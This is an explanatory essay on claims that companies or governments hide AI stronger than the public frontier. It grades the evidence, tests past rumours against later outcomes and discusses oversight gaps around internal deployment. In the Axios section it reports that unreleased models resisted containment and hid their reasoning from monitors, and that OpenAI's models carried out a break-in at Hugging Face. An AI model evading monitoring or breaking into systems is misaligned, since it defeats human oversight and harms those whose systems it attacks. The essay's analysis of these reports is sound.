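# Speculation about secret superior AI and its effect on the debate about AI risk

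## What is claimed about hidden AI systems, and why it is hard to check

The strongest AI systems in everyday use are large models that a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train at great expense and sell access to. Many people believe that an intelligence agency, a company or a rival country is keeping something better out of public view. A claim of a hidden lead is a claim that some organisation or country secretly has AI well beyond the public frontier, meaning the most capable AI system whose existence and abilities are on the public record.

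What people believe about hidden AI systems affects how they argue about AI risk. Someone who thinks a rival is secretly years ahead has a reason to race and cut corners on safety, while people who think the chatbot on their phone is the best AI there is may see no urgency about safety. The suspicion is partly correct, because AI companies do hold models stronger than the ones they sell. In November 2026, OpenAI and an outside evaluator published findings about some of these models. It is still unclear which actors hold such systems and how far ahead the systems are.

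### Three claims that people run together

The claim that governments have secret, superior AI often rests on secondhand accounts from soldiers. *Anthropic, Hegseth, and the Strange Politics of Control*, a newsletter essay by The AI Philosopher, cites a veteran and several military officers who say that public technology is years behind what the top of the defence establishment uses. The writer concludes that the same may be true of AI.

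Another suspicion is that companies have made a breakthrough and are keeping it secret. OpenAI once did roughly that. Its Q* project existed by November 2023, but the company did not release o1, a model much better than its predecessors in some areas, until September 2024. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck puts the period of secrecy at ten months.

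*Risk Spectrum for Undisclosed AGI Development and Deployment*, a pseudonymous forum post (Blindfayth, 2025), describes a scenario in which a country builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as good as people at most mental work), treats it as a national security asset and never reveals its full abilities. The post lists the United States, China, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as candidates.

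Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. OpenAI's ten months of silence about o1 are good evidence that companies delay announcing their systems, but not that an intelligence agency has trained anything. Outsiders also get a late check on what a company was hiding because it eventually has to sell something, which an agency never has to do.

### What an outsider can and cannot see

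Anyone with access to a released model can test it. An unreleased model is one that a developer has trained and may use internally but does not offer to the public. *Under the Radar*, a policy paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the Trump administration, says that such models are universal in the industry for a mundane reason: each generation is better than the last, but engineers need weeks to make it refuse harmful requests, reduce its running costs and improve it on important tasks. Meanwhile, the company's staff use it, largely for AI research. One developer, Safe Superintelligence, has never released a model, and the institute says that the US government has no visibility into it.

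Release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its public release. Published figures are hard to compare because they are measured from different starting points. Buck counts from the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and gets about seven months for GPT-4. The America First Policy Institute counts from OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024 to the release four months later, a period when o3's existence was already public knowledge. Buck notes that Anthropic published evaluation results for Mythos one month after it began using the model internally, when it had no plan to release the model.

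How long a company could hide a lead depends on how long it takes outsiders to learn of its model. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. Buck thinks that competition has since pushed companies to release sooner, but expects the delay to grow again if one company becomes confident that it is solidly ahead. Companies may never release some models. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 interviewed researchers gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected public release. One interviewee described a company training a big model, keeping it internal, and selling cheaper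 models trained on its outputs.

A company can also be ahead without any secret model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately drop "exclusively". They count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. They want figures on computing power partly because a model's effective abilities grow considerably with more computation per task. The same model may therefore be stronger inside the company than outside, and testing the public version would not reveal this.

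The law makes hidden systems a little easier to check. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice asks them to describe the role a model plays in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers should tell the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is so unclear that a working internal system can escape the rules altogether.

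Governments also use AI models on networks whose details are secret, which is called classified deployment. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is for information up to the secret level and level 7 is for highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) noted that officials did not give the timing, the contract values or the models that would run first. By September officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) in DefenseScoop. Outsiders therefore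 know the suppliers but not the exact models. The tuned versions may well behave differently from anything on sale, but they are adaptations of commercial systems.

People can easily mistake early use of AI for a hidden lead. Fortune (2024) described how US intelligence agencies took up generative AI long before the boom. In the case that impressed them, the AI found twice as many companies in suspicious fentanyl commerce as human analysts had, and 400% more people. The AI came from a Silicon Valley contractor working on unclassified data, but a loose retelling makes it sound as if spies had secret AI.

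### Four grades of support

Claims of a hidden lead come with support of very uneven quality. At the bottom is bare speculation, which supplies reasons why somebody would hide a system and no sign that anybody has. Blindfayth's post is a pure case. It lists six scenarios for hidden AGI and attaches a probability to each, for instance 35–40% for a company that keeps AGI to itself and 20–25% for the secretive state. The post contains no evidence for any of these numbers. Added up, they come to between 90% and 115%. If the scenarios exclude one another, that leaves almost no room for a world in which nobody hides AGI. If they are shares of the hidden cases only, the post never gives the chance that there is a hidden case at all. (LessWrong, the forum in question, rejected the post as probably the output of a language model.)

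An anonymous insider report is better, because somebody claims to have seen or heard something, but the reader gets neither the name nor the evidence. The America First Policy Institute relies on one when it cites "some reports" that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June 2026. Later information makes this look plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased Anthropic models that an outside evaluator learned about, the earliest of which finished training in July. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether that model is the one in the rumour, since Anthropic gave the evaluator different codenames from the ones it uses internally.

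The next kind of claim is a developer's own disclosure, where a company puts its name to a checkable statement or a number. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better), and plotted an internal model alongside them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that companies normally guard such figures as trade secrets, and that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki justified the release by saying shared safety measures were urgent. He also had a motive to release the figures, because they support his case for an industry limit on development. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so outsiders cannot rerun the test. thezvi's blog commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that OpenAI admits the sample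 is small and that the measure ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) is an independent analysis, but it relies on OpenAI's figures. It fits a trend to them without including the internal model.

Outside measurement is the strongest grade of evidence, and so far it has mostly come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR says that any company could have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact what they liked, and METR flagged redactions only where it thought they mattered to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting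 comparisons between the companies.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) falls between disclosure and measurement, since METR worked mainly from Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said this was because the material is commercially sensitive and could serve as a road map for others to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The public therefore gets a verdict from an organisation that saw the evidence, which is much better than a rumour, but readers cannot check it independently and have to decide how far to trust it.

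### What a testable claim looks like

The claim that "the government has AI that is years ahead" cannot be tested as it stands, because it does not specify which agency has the system, what it is ahead at and by how much, since when, or what traces it ought to have left. The America First Policy Institute claims that in early 2026 the top companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier. This claim is far more useful, whether or not it is right, because it specifies a small set of companies, a date and the size of the lead, and METR had access to four companies' best internal models at about that time. The paper does not explain how it arrived at two months, which is a weakness, but someone with access could show the number to be wrong.

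The signs of a hidden AI system depend on who built it. A company's hidden model leads to talk among staff, jumps in what the company can do and, usually, a product some months later. A state that trained its own would need chips, electricity and scarce specialists, which are difficult to hide at scale. A system can also be secret from some groups and known to others. Kokotajlo's example is the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

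### Errors in both directions

An outsider can overestimate what is hidden or underestimate it, and secrecy leaves room for both because silence looks the same in either case. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{lead} \mid \text{silence})}{P(\text{no lead} \mid \text{silence})} = \frac{P(\text{lead})}{P(\text{no lead})} \times \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{lead})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{no lead})}$$

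If an agency never comments on its systems, its silence is equally likely whether or not it has a secret superior AI, so the silence gives nobody a reason to change their mind. This is why a sceptic and a believer can both feel vindicated by it. Silence is informative when it breaks a habit, for example if a company that regularly published scores for its internal models suddenly stopped.

Public information can lead people to underestimate AI progress. METR read both the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026 and, according to ETV Bharat, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Peter Wildeford's argument that the speed-up in AI progress is visible only when unreleased models are counted. Someone who dismissed all talk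 of hidden models as conspiracy theory would have missed this acceleration.

The AI Philosopher's essay relies on an anecdote that can't show how often the military is decades ahead. In 2017 a veteran told the writer that the military had been using high-definition video in the 1980s, decades before it reached most homes. Even if this is true, it is one success that somebody remembered because it was striking. To learn how often the military is decades ahead, one would also have to count the technologies where it was level or behind, and the cases where it bought the same product as everyone else. The anecdote doesn't establish a secret lead even for video, since the military can use an expensive early version that is neither secret nor unique. The writer also argues that states have an incentive to hide their research. They do, but that isn't evidence that they have made a breakthrough.

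When the essay was written, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just blacklisted Anthropic because the company would not give the military full control of its software. He would have had little reason to care if the government had AI years ahead of Anthropic's. The writer admits that his motive is "unclear", then suggests that the quarrel may be posturing to make China think the United States needs Anthropic. Blindfayth's secretive state similarly releases weak models to mask strong ones. A believer who accepts this reasoning can treat any denial as confirmation.

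Deception does happen, so the suggestion is not absurd in itself. The trouble is that it cannot work in both directions. For any observation, such as a public quarrel,

$$P(\text{lead}) = P(\text{lead} \mid \text{quarrel})\,P(\text{quarrel}) + P(\text{lead} \mid \text{no quarrel})\,P(\text{no quarrel})$$

If a quarrel raises the probability of a hidden system, the absence of a quarrel must lower it, because the initial probability is the average of the probabilities after each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. By the writer's reasoning, a friendly contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon would have had to count as evidence against secret government AI. But believers seem much more likely to have taken it as evidence of secret cooperation.

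## Rumours of secret breakthroughs inside AI companies and how they turned out

Companies release products, publish papers and sometimes answer questions in court, so outsiders can compare old rumours with what came out later. Enough time has passed to do this for most of the famous rumours from before 2026. The 2026 claims are harder to judge in some ways and easier in others, since several came from the companies themselves and one came with a proof that anybody could run through a checker.

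### From Facebook's chatbots to Claude 3.5 Opus

In the summer of 2017 newspapers falsely reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a language that humans couldn't follow. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), a public paper by Lewis and colleagues at Facebook, had described the chatbots weeks earlier. The researchers had trained two programs to bargain over books, hats and balls, then let them improve by playing against each other. The programs earned points for good deals but not for good English, so their messages drifted into repetitive strings of English words. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they let only one side learn and kept the other side's English fixed. They made this change to fix the training, not out of panic.

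In September 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that "AGI has been achieved internally", which a pseudonymous account on X had also been claiming that month. He soon edited the comment to say he was joking, and nothing OpenAI released over the next two years gave reason to doubt him. The claim was false, though a screenshot taken before the edit still looks like an admission.

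OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 and took him back within days. Reuters then reported, citing unnamed sources, that staff researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. It also reported that some people at the company thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. The reporters had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon quoted a source who said that the board never received one. According to Reuters, the ability that had impressed people was solving maths problems at the level of a schoolchild.

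Q* was a real project, and it mattered because, as Buck's account implies, it led to o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. So the insiders were right that they had something new, but wrong about the danger, or at least about how soon it would come, because o1 went on sale the next year without causing a catastrophe. The letter's role in the firing remains disputed. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode, and in its summary of the findings, OpenAI attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI is an interested party, but the rumour is partly true at best.

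"What did Ilya see?" became a running joke about the same events. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman, and people guessed that something frightening in the laboratory had made him do it. Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He described a 52-page memo to the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other, and he said he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. The rumour is probably false, because these complaints are about Altman's conduct as a manager and there is no public evidence that Sutskever was also worried about a hidden system. His testimony can't rule that out, though, because he was only answering the lawyers' questions.

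The last of these older cases is unresolved. In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger sibling of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, later that year, but it never did. In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished the model, found that it worked well, and kept it internal to generate training data for Sonnet. The next month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that any larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. He did not say whether Anthropic had trained 3.5 Opus, how good it was, or why it was never released. It is plausible that a company would use an unreleased model to train another, and one of the researchers interviewed about automating AI research described a company doing this, but outsiders can't check SemiAnalysis's account or Amodei's.

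### January 2025: superintelligence next month

By the start of 2025, OpenAI was selling o1 and had announced a stronger successor, o3, but not released it. Its staff were posting excited hints on X, and Altman had written on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. These conditions favoured rumours, and within weeks a claim that OpenAI had already built AGI in private went viral, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*.

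The best version of the argument came from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI. He pointed out that reasoning models can produce the data needed to train stronger reasoning models, so each generation could improve the next. He compared the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 to the steady rise in the scores of AlphaGo, the program that taught itself to beat the best Go players. He then suggested that OpenAI might have "broken out", meaning that it had reached the point where o4 or o5 could take over AI research and do the rest. His evidence was the improvement curve, which the public could also see, and the mood of OpenAI's employees on social media. The mechanism he described was sound, but he was guessing that OpenAI had already reached that point.

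An Axios report then seemed to confirm the rumour. It said that an unnamed leading AI company would soon announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents", that Altman would brief US officials behind closed doors on 30 January, and that OpenAI staff were telling friends they were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. BGR's *Sam Altman denies AGI release as reports swirl about US government meetings* (2025) noted that nobody knew whether the briefing was related to agents. Readers who combined the three claims could conclude that OpenAI was about to show the government a superintelligence.

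Altman denied the rumour on 20 January. He wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and that fans should cut their expectations a hundredfold. Noam Brown, one of the company's leading researchers, had already written that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. BGR's writer reasonably remarked that he wouldn't expect a chief executive to confirm AGI on X before the company was ready. But Altman had little to gain from a lie that the next few product launches would expose, and he usually overstates progress rather than understating it. OpenAI did have o3, which it released to the public in April. The rumour was false, though the technique behind it was real and important.

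In the same month that some people believed OpenAI was hiding superintelligence, others believed it was hiding a lack of progress. Nolan thought that the OpenAI posts were also a response to reports that progress at the big laboratories had stalled and that some could not get better results out of their new models. Some companies may well have had a disappointing training run, but progress continued and later accelerated, contrary to what the sceptics expected.

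### Mythos and the proofs of 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, published test results, and gave access to selected organisations. It said that it didn't plan to sell the model generally because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. A claim that a company was holding back a model it thought too capable for the public would have been right in this case, but Anthropic had disclosed the model itself, so this wasn't an example of a company hiding a lead of years.

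The public learned of OpenAI's hidden model through its work in mathematics. In September 2026 the company announced that its technology had been key to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

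Whether the Navier–Stokes problem is solved depends on how it is interpreted. According to Scientific American, the proof settles the question as Clay wrote it. However, it relies on forcing, an outside push on the fluid, and many experts had pictured the problem without one. Nobody knows whether the method can work without forcing. OpenAI's model undoubtedly exists and can do research-level mathematics, and the machine-checked results are solid, but mathematicians will need a long time to sort through the rest.

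Anthropic's case is the most important because a claim went from exaggeration to fact in about three months. Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which the function equals zero. Some zeros are at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis states that all the others have real part 1/2. If true, it tells mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out.

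In August Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros obey the hypothesis, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model wrote 31 million tokens (word fragments), went through 650 ideas that didn't work, and then directed about 60 helper copies of itself. Anthropic said it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

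Some people evidently heard that Claude had solved it, because Scientific American ran a correction under the headline *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Its writer called the result a real advance but said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. That was a reasonable reading, because even a bound of 100% would not prove the hypothesis. Infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0% of an infinite set.

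On 20 November Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had reviewed the August result, announced that he and Claude had a full proof. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day with "full confidence". The volunteers had checked four things:

- The statement in the code is the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had vetted it.
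- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same file out.
- The code proves that statement and not some easier one that resembles it. Two independent tools compared the two and found that they match exactly.
- The proof is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted it, and two of them come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

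Most claims about a company's hidden AI have to be taken on trust, but the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not. Proofs are easy to check even when they are hard to find, so it makes no difference whether Anthropic is honest or whether Claude understands anything. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version of Lean's checker is unlikely to appear in another version written in a different language. Formal recognition will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. At the start of December the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it had not decided what to do about a proof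 that relied so heavily on an AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, a Japanese news digest, says that Clay has moved the hypothesis from its unsolved problems to its "active" ones, but it credits the proof to the wrong mathematician, so the report needs confirming.

Alpöge did exaggerate one part of the claim. He wrote that the written-out argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, and three days later he admitted that the figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the true length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge also conceded that much of the code was unnecessary. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic soon cut it to about 76,000 lines, which mathematicians outside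 the company checked again without finding an error. In December, The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still gave the length as 250,000 pages. It also wrote as though the proof had yet to be verified, which understated how certain the result is.

The proof is only partial evidence of a hidden lead. It shows that Anthropic had a system that could do something no person had managed in 167 years, but not which system it was. Alpöge's note didn't specify the version of Claude, and later press reports said it was unreleased. Those reports are probably right, given what Anthropic disclosed in August, but the Lean code can't confirm them or show whether a model already on sale would have succeeded with enough time and the same mathematician. Alpöge chose the approach, and says that Claude overtook him near the end. The proof is also evidence about mathematics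 only, where a computer can check the answers and a model can learn from millions of attempts, conditions that many other kinds of work lack.

Anthropic did keep the result secret for about five days. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alpöge said that the discovery came late on a Sunday night and that he asked Amodei about announcing it because the company was about to list its shares. He published it that Friday, a day after the listing.

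### The Axios report of 24 November

The most serious insider claim so far came four days after the Riemann announcement. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they sell, with rapid gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. According to the report, the models had proved difficult to contain in internal tests, and some had concealed their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

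Mills also reported, to much less attention, that the internal models are not yet superintelligent in the usual sense of surpassing human intellect in virtually every field. If people inside OpenAI did not think it had superintelligence in November 2026, then older rumours that it already did in January 2025 were wrong.

The sourcing is much better than that of any earlier rumour, but it has gaps. The sources are unnamed, and Mills doesn't say how many of the two dozen had used the models, how many worked at each company, or how many supported each claim. Some of the sources were outside the companies. Those who took part in the same internal arguments aren't independent, since they may all be repeating the same few test results. Alarmed employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so two dozen sources can't show what share of the staff agrees with them.

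Mills's report gives no test score, no estimate in months and no definition of "far more powerful", so a reader can't tell whether the sources mean one ordinary model generation or something bigger. The researchers were "shocked", which shows that something improved faster than they expected, but not by how much. Strong reactions from staff don't establish that a breakthrough is large. OpenAI's staff were "spooked" in January 2025 by what was at most a model that the public was using by the spring.

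Most of the evidence for the report is public. Mills points to the Riemann proof, OpenAI's hundreds of proofs and the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged that its own models carried out the break-in. The proofs are good evidence of ability in mathematics, and the break-in is good evidence that containment has failed at least once, but neither is much evidence about the other fields on the list. Inc. Russia adds that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed pauses in training and a delay to its GPT-6.1 Astra model while it met its own safety requirements. The same article concludes that nobody outside the companies can assess the claims because the models' characteristics are not public. That is nearly right, though OpenAI had published a loss curve that included one internal model, and METR had seen some of Anthropic's evidence.

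The companies' replies are also evidence, because a false story would probably have drawn a denial. Altman flatly denied the January 2025 rumour when it spread. In November 2026, neither the OpenAI nor the Anthropic spokesperson, as quoted, disputed that the hidden models were much stronger. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security.

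The warnings seem unlikely to be a sales pitch, even though a model too powerful to release makes its developer look good. These sources accused their executives of being out of touch and feared that they would put profit first, which isn't how companies advertise. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price in early trading that day. The drop may have had other causes, but investors at least didn't treat the news as a boast.

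The exaggeration began with the headline of Mills's text, which reads "models too powerful to ever release", although the text itself describes a debate about whether to stop releasing frontier models. By the evening, a commentator quoted by IBTimes UK was announcing a "cognitive nuclear bomb", and several Democratic politicians had taken up the story. Stronger models have been confirmed to exist, but it is not yet known how much stronger they are or whether they can be controlled.

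### What the list can and cannot show

| Claim | Where it came from | What came out later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's chatbots invented a language and staff shut them down (2017) | Press retellings of a public paper | The bots drifted from English, and researchers changed the training | False |
| OpenAI has AGI (September 2023) | Altman's Reddit comment | He said that he was joking | False |
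| Q* is a danger to humanity, and a letter about it got Altman fired (November 2023) | Unnamed sources in Reuters | The project led to o1; the letter's role remains in dispute | Partly true |
| Sutskever saw something terrifying (from November 2023) | Online joke | Under oath he complained about Altman's conduct | Probably false |
| Anthropic kept Claude 3.5 Opus to train Sonnet (December 2024) | SemiAnalysis | Amodei denied that a larger model helped train Sonnet | Open |
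| OpenAI has AGI or superintelligence (January 2025) | Branwen's post, staff hints, Axios | Altman denied it; OpenAI released o3 in April | False |
| Anthropic is holding back Mythos (spring 2026) | Anthropic | The company gave access to selected organisations | Confirmed |
| An OpenAI model solves research problems in mathematics (September and October 2026) | OpenAI | Many results have Lean proofs; others may contain errors | Largely confirmed |
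| Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Alpöge | Independent checkers accepted the proof; Clay has not decided on the prize | Confirmed |
| Hidden models are far stronger and can't be controlled (November 2026) | More than two dozen unnamed sources in Axios | Public proofs and incidents support part of it | Existence confirmed, the rest open |

It's tempting to count the verdicts and conclude that rumours are right some fixed share of the time. The count would mean very little, because these are the rumours that people remember. Suppose a share $p$ of all rumours is true, and that people remember true ones with probability $r_T$ and false ones with probability $r_F$. The share of true rumours among the remembered ones is then

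$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{remembered}) = \frac{p\,r_T}{p\,r_T + (1-p)\,r_F}$$

Selective memory can make rumours seem more or less accurate than they were. Suppose 20% of all rumours are true. If people remember half of the true ones and a tenth of the false ones, 56% of the rumours they remember are true. If they remember half of the false ones, because those are funnier or more frightening, and a tenth of the true ones, only 5% are true. Nobody knows which way memory is skewed for AI rumours. It is probably skewed both ways, since Facebook's chatbots became famous for being absurd and Q* became famous because something came of it.

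The list also leaves out secrets that never produced a famous rumour, such as any model that a company trained, used and quietly replaced. Several rows contain more than one claim. The Q* rumour, for example, counts as right about OpenAI having a new method but wrong about humanity being in danger.

The older cases show how rumours go wrong. Where a story had any basis, it was a real training method or model, and people retelling it exaggerated its power or how close it was, or added a dramatic motive. Facebook's bots did drift from English, Q* did become o1, and o3 did exist. Until the end of 2025, believing every rumour about a new method but doubting every rumour about what it meant for the world would have worked quite well.

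The same rule does less well in 2026. It works for August, when people described a better bound as a solution, and to some extent for Navier–Stokes. It fails for the Riemann hypothesis. That claim was about as grand as a mathematical claim can be, and it came from an employee of the company in the week of its stock market listing, but it was true. A reader who discounted it as usual would have been proved wrong within a day. Common Dreams was still calling the proof unverified after the Lean volunteers had certified it.

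One reason is that the sources changed. The early rumours came from outsiders or anonymous insiders describing something nobody could inspect, whereas in 2026 the companies released what they were describing. The other is that the models got better while the rumours stayed much the same. People said that companies had superhuman AI when Q* could do schoolchildren's sums, and they still say it now that a model has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The claim was false in 2023 and is still false for nearly every field, but it's much closer to true than it was, and its past failures are a poor guide to how long it will stay false.

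If the Axios report fits the old pattern, the hidden models are real but "too powerful to ever release" is an exaggeration, and the companies will sell models of that strength once they have added safeguards. If Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months still holds, it should be clear by the autumn of 2027 whether this has happened. If the companies instead keep improving their internal models while the ones on sale do not improve, the headline will have been more accurate than the pattern suggests.

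## Could a government be hiding a far stronger system?

Product releases settled most of the old rumours about AI companies. But an intelligence agency can keep a discovery secret for decades, and believers in secret government AI can point to several cases where one did.

### Agencies that really were ahead

The best of these cases comes from cryptography. For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. With public-key cryptography, anybody can encrypt a message using a key that the recipient has published, and only the recipient's private key will decrypt it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published RSA, the best-known public-key method, in 1977. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, already had both. James Ellis had described the idea in an internal report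 in 1970, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked out practical methods a few years later. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* records that GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

GCHQ was about six years ahead of public researchers on the idea of public-key cryptography and four years ahead on RSA, and the public found out 27 years after Ellis's report. But GCHQ gained surprisingly little from its lead. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier points out that the British didn't see their method as a way to distribute keys and never thought of digital signatures, now two of its main uses. Unlike people securing armies, those securing businesses and private citizens ran into these problems immediately.

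The second case involves the US National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. In the early 1970s the US standards bureau wanted an encryption method for general use, and NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* records that the bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate the candidates. IBM supplied the winner, DES, which scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes in part of a secret key through small lookup tables, or S-boxes. Anyone tracing one message through the rounds soon loses track of it, because unknown key bits enter at every table.

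Differential cryptanalysis avoids this by tracing two messages at once and looking only at the difference between them. Let $a$ and $b$ be the corresponding pieces of the two messages, $k$ the key bits, and $\oplus$ an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Then

$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$$

Because the key cancels out, the attacker knows the difference going into the table without knowing the key. Some tables turn a given input difference into one particular output difference much more often than would happen by chance. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use that bias to recover the key.

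Academics published this technique around 1990, but IBM's designers had known it by 1974 and had built the tables to resist it. One of them, Coppersmith, explained this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). For any nonzero input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible input pairs may produce the same output difference, so a pattern that has to pass through $n$ such tables survives with a probability of at most about $(1/4)^n$. The academics' attack therefore needed more than $10^{14}$ messages of the attacker's choosing, encrypted by the victim's own machine, which was too many to be practical. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed the technique and weakened the American advantage over other countries. Coppersmith doesn't say when the NSA learned of it, so the sixteen-year lead was IBM's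 at least as much as the NSA's.

Stealth aircraft are the most tangible example. Lockheed flew a prototype in 1977, and the F-117 attack aircraft entered service in 1983, but the Air Force did not show it to the public until November 1988. However, Lockheed's engineers designed its shape using a method that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in 1962.

A more recent case is Flame, spying software that security researchers found in 2012. It had used a forged certificate to pass itself off as a genuine Microsoft update. The cryptanalyst Marc Stevens analyzed the certificate and found an unpublished variant of a known mathematical attack. Whoever wrote Flame, almost certainly a state, was ahead of published research on that point.

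### Secrets that bred false beliefs

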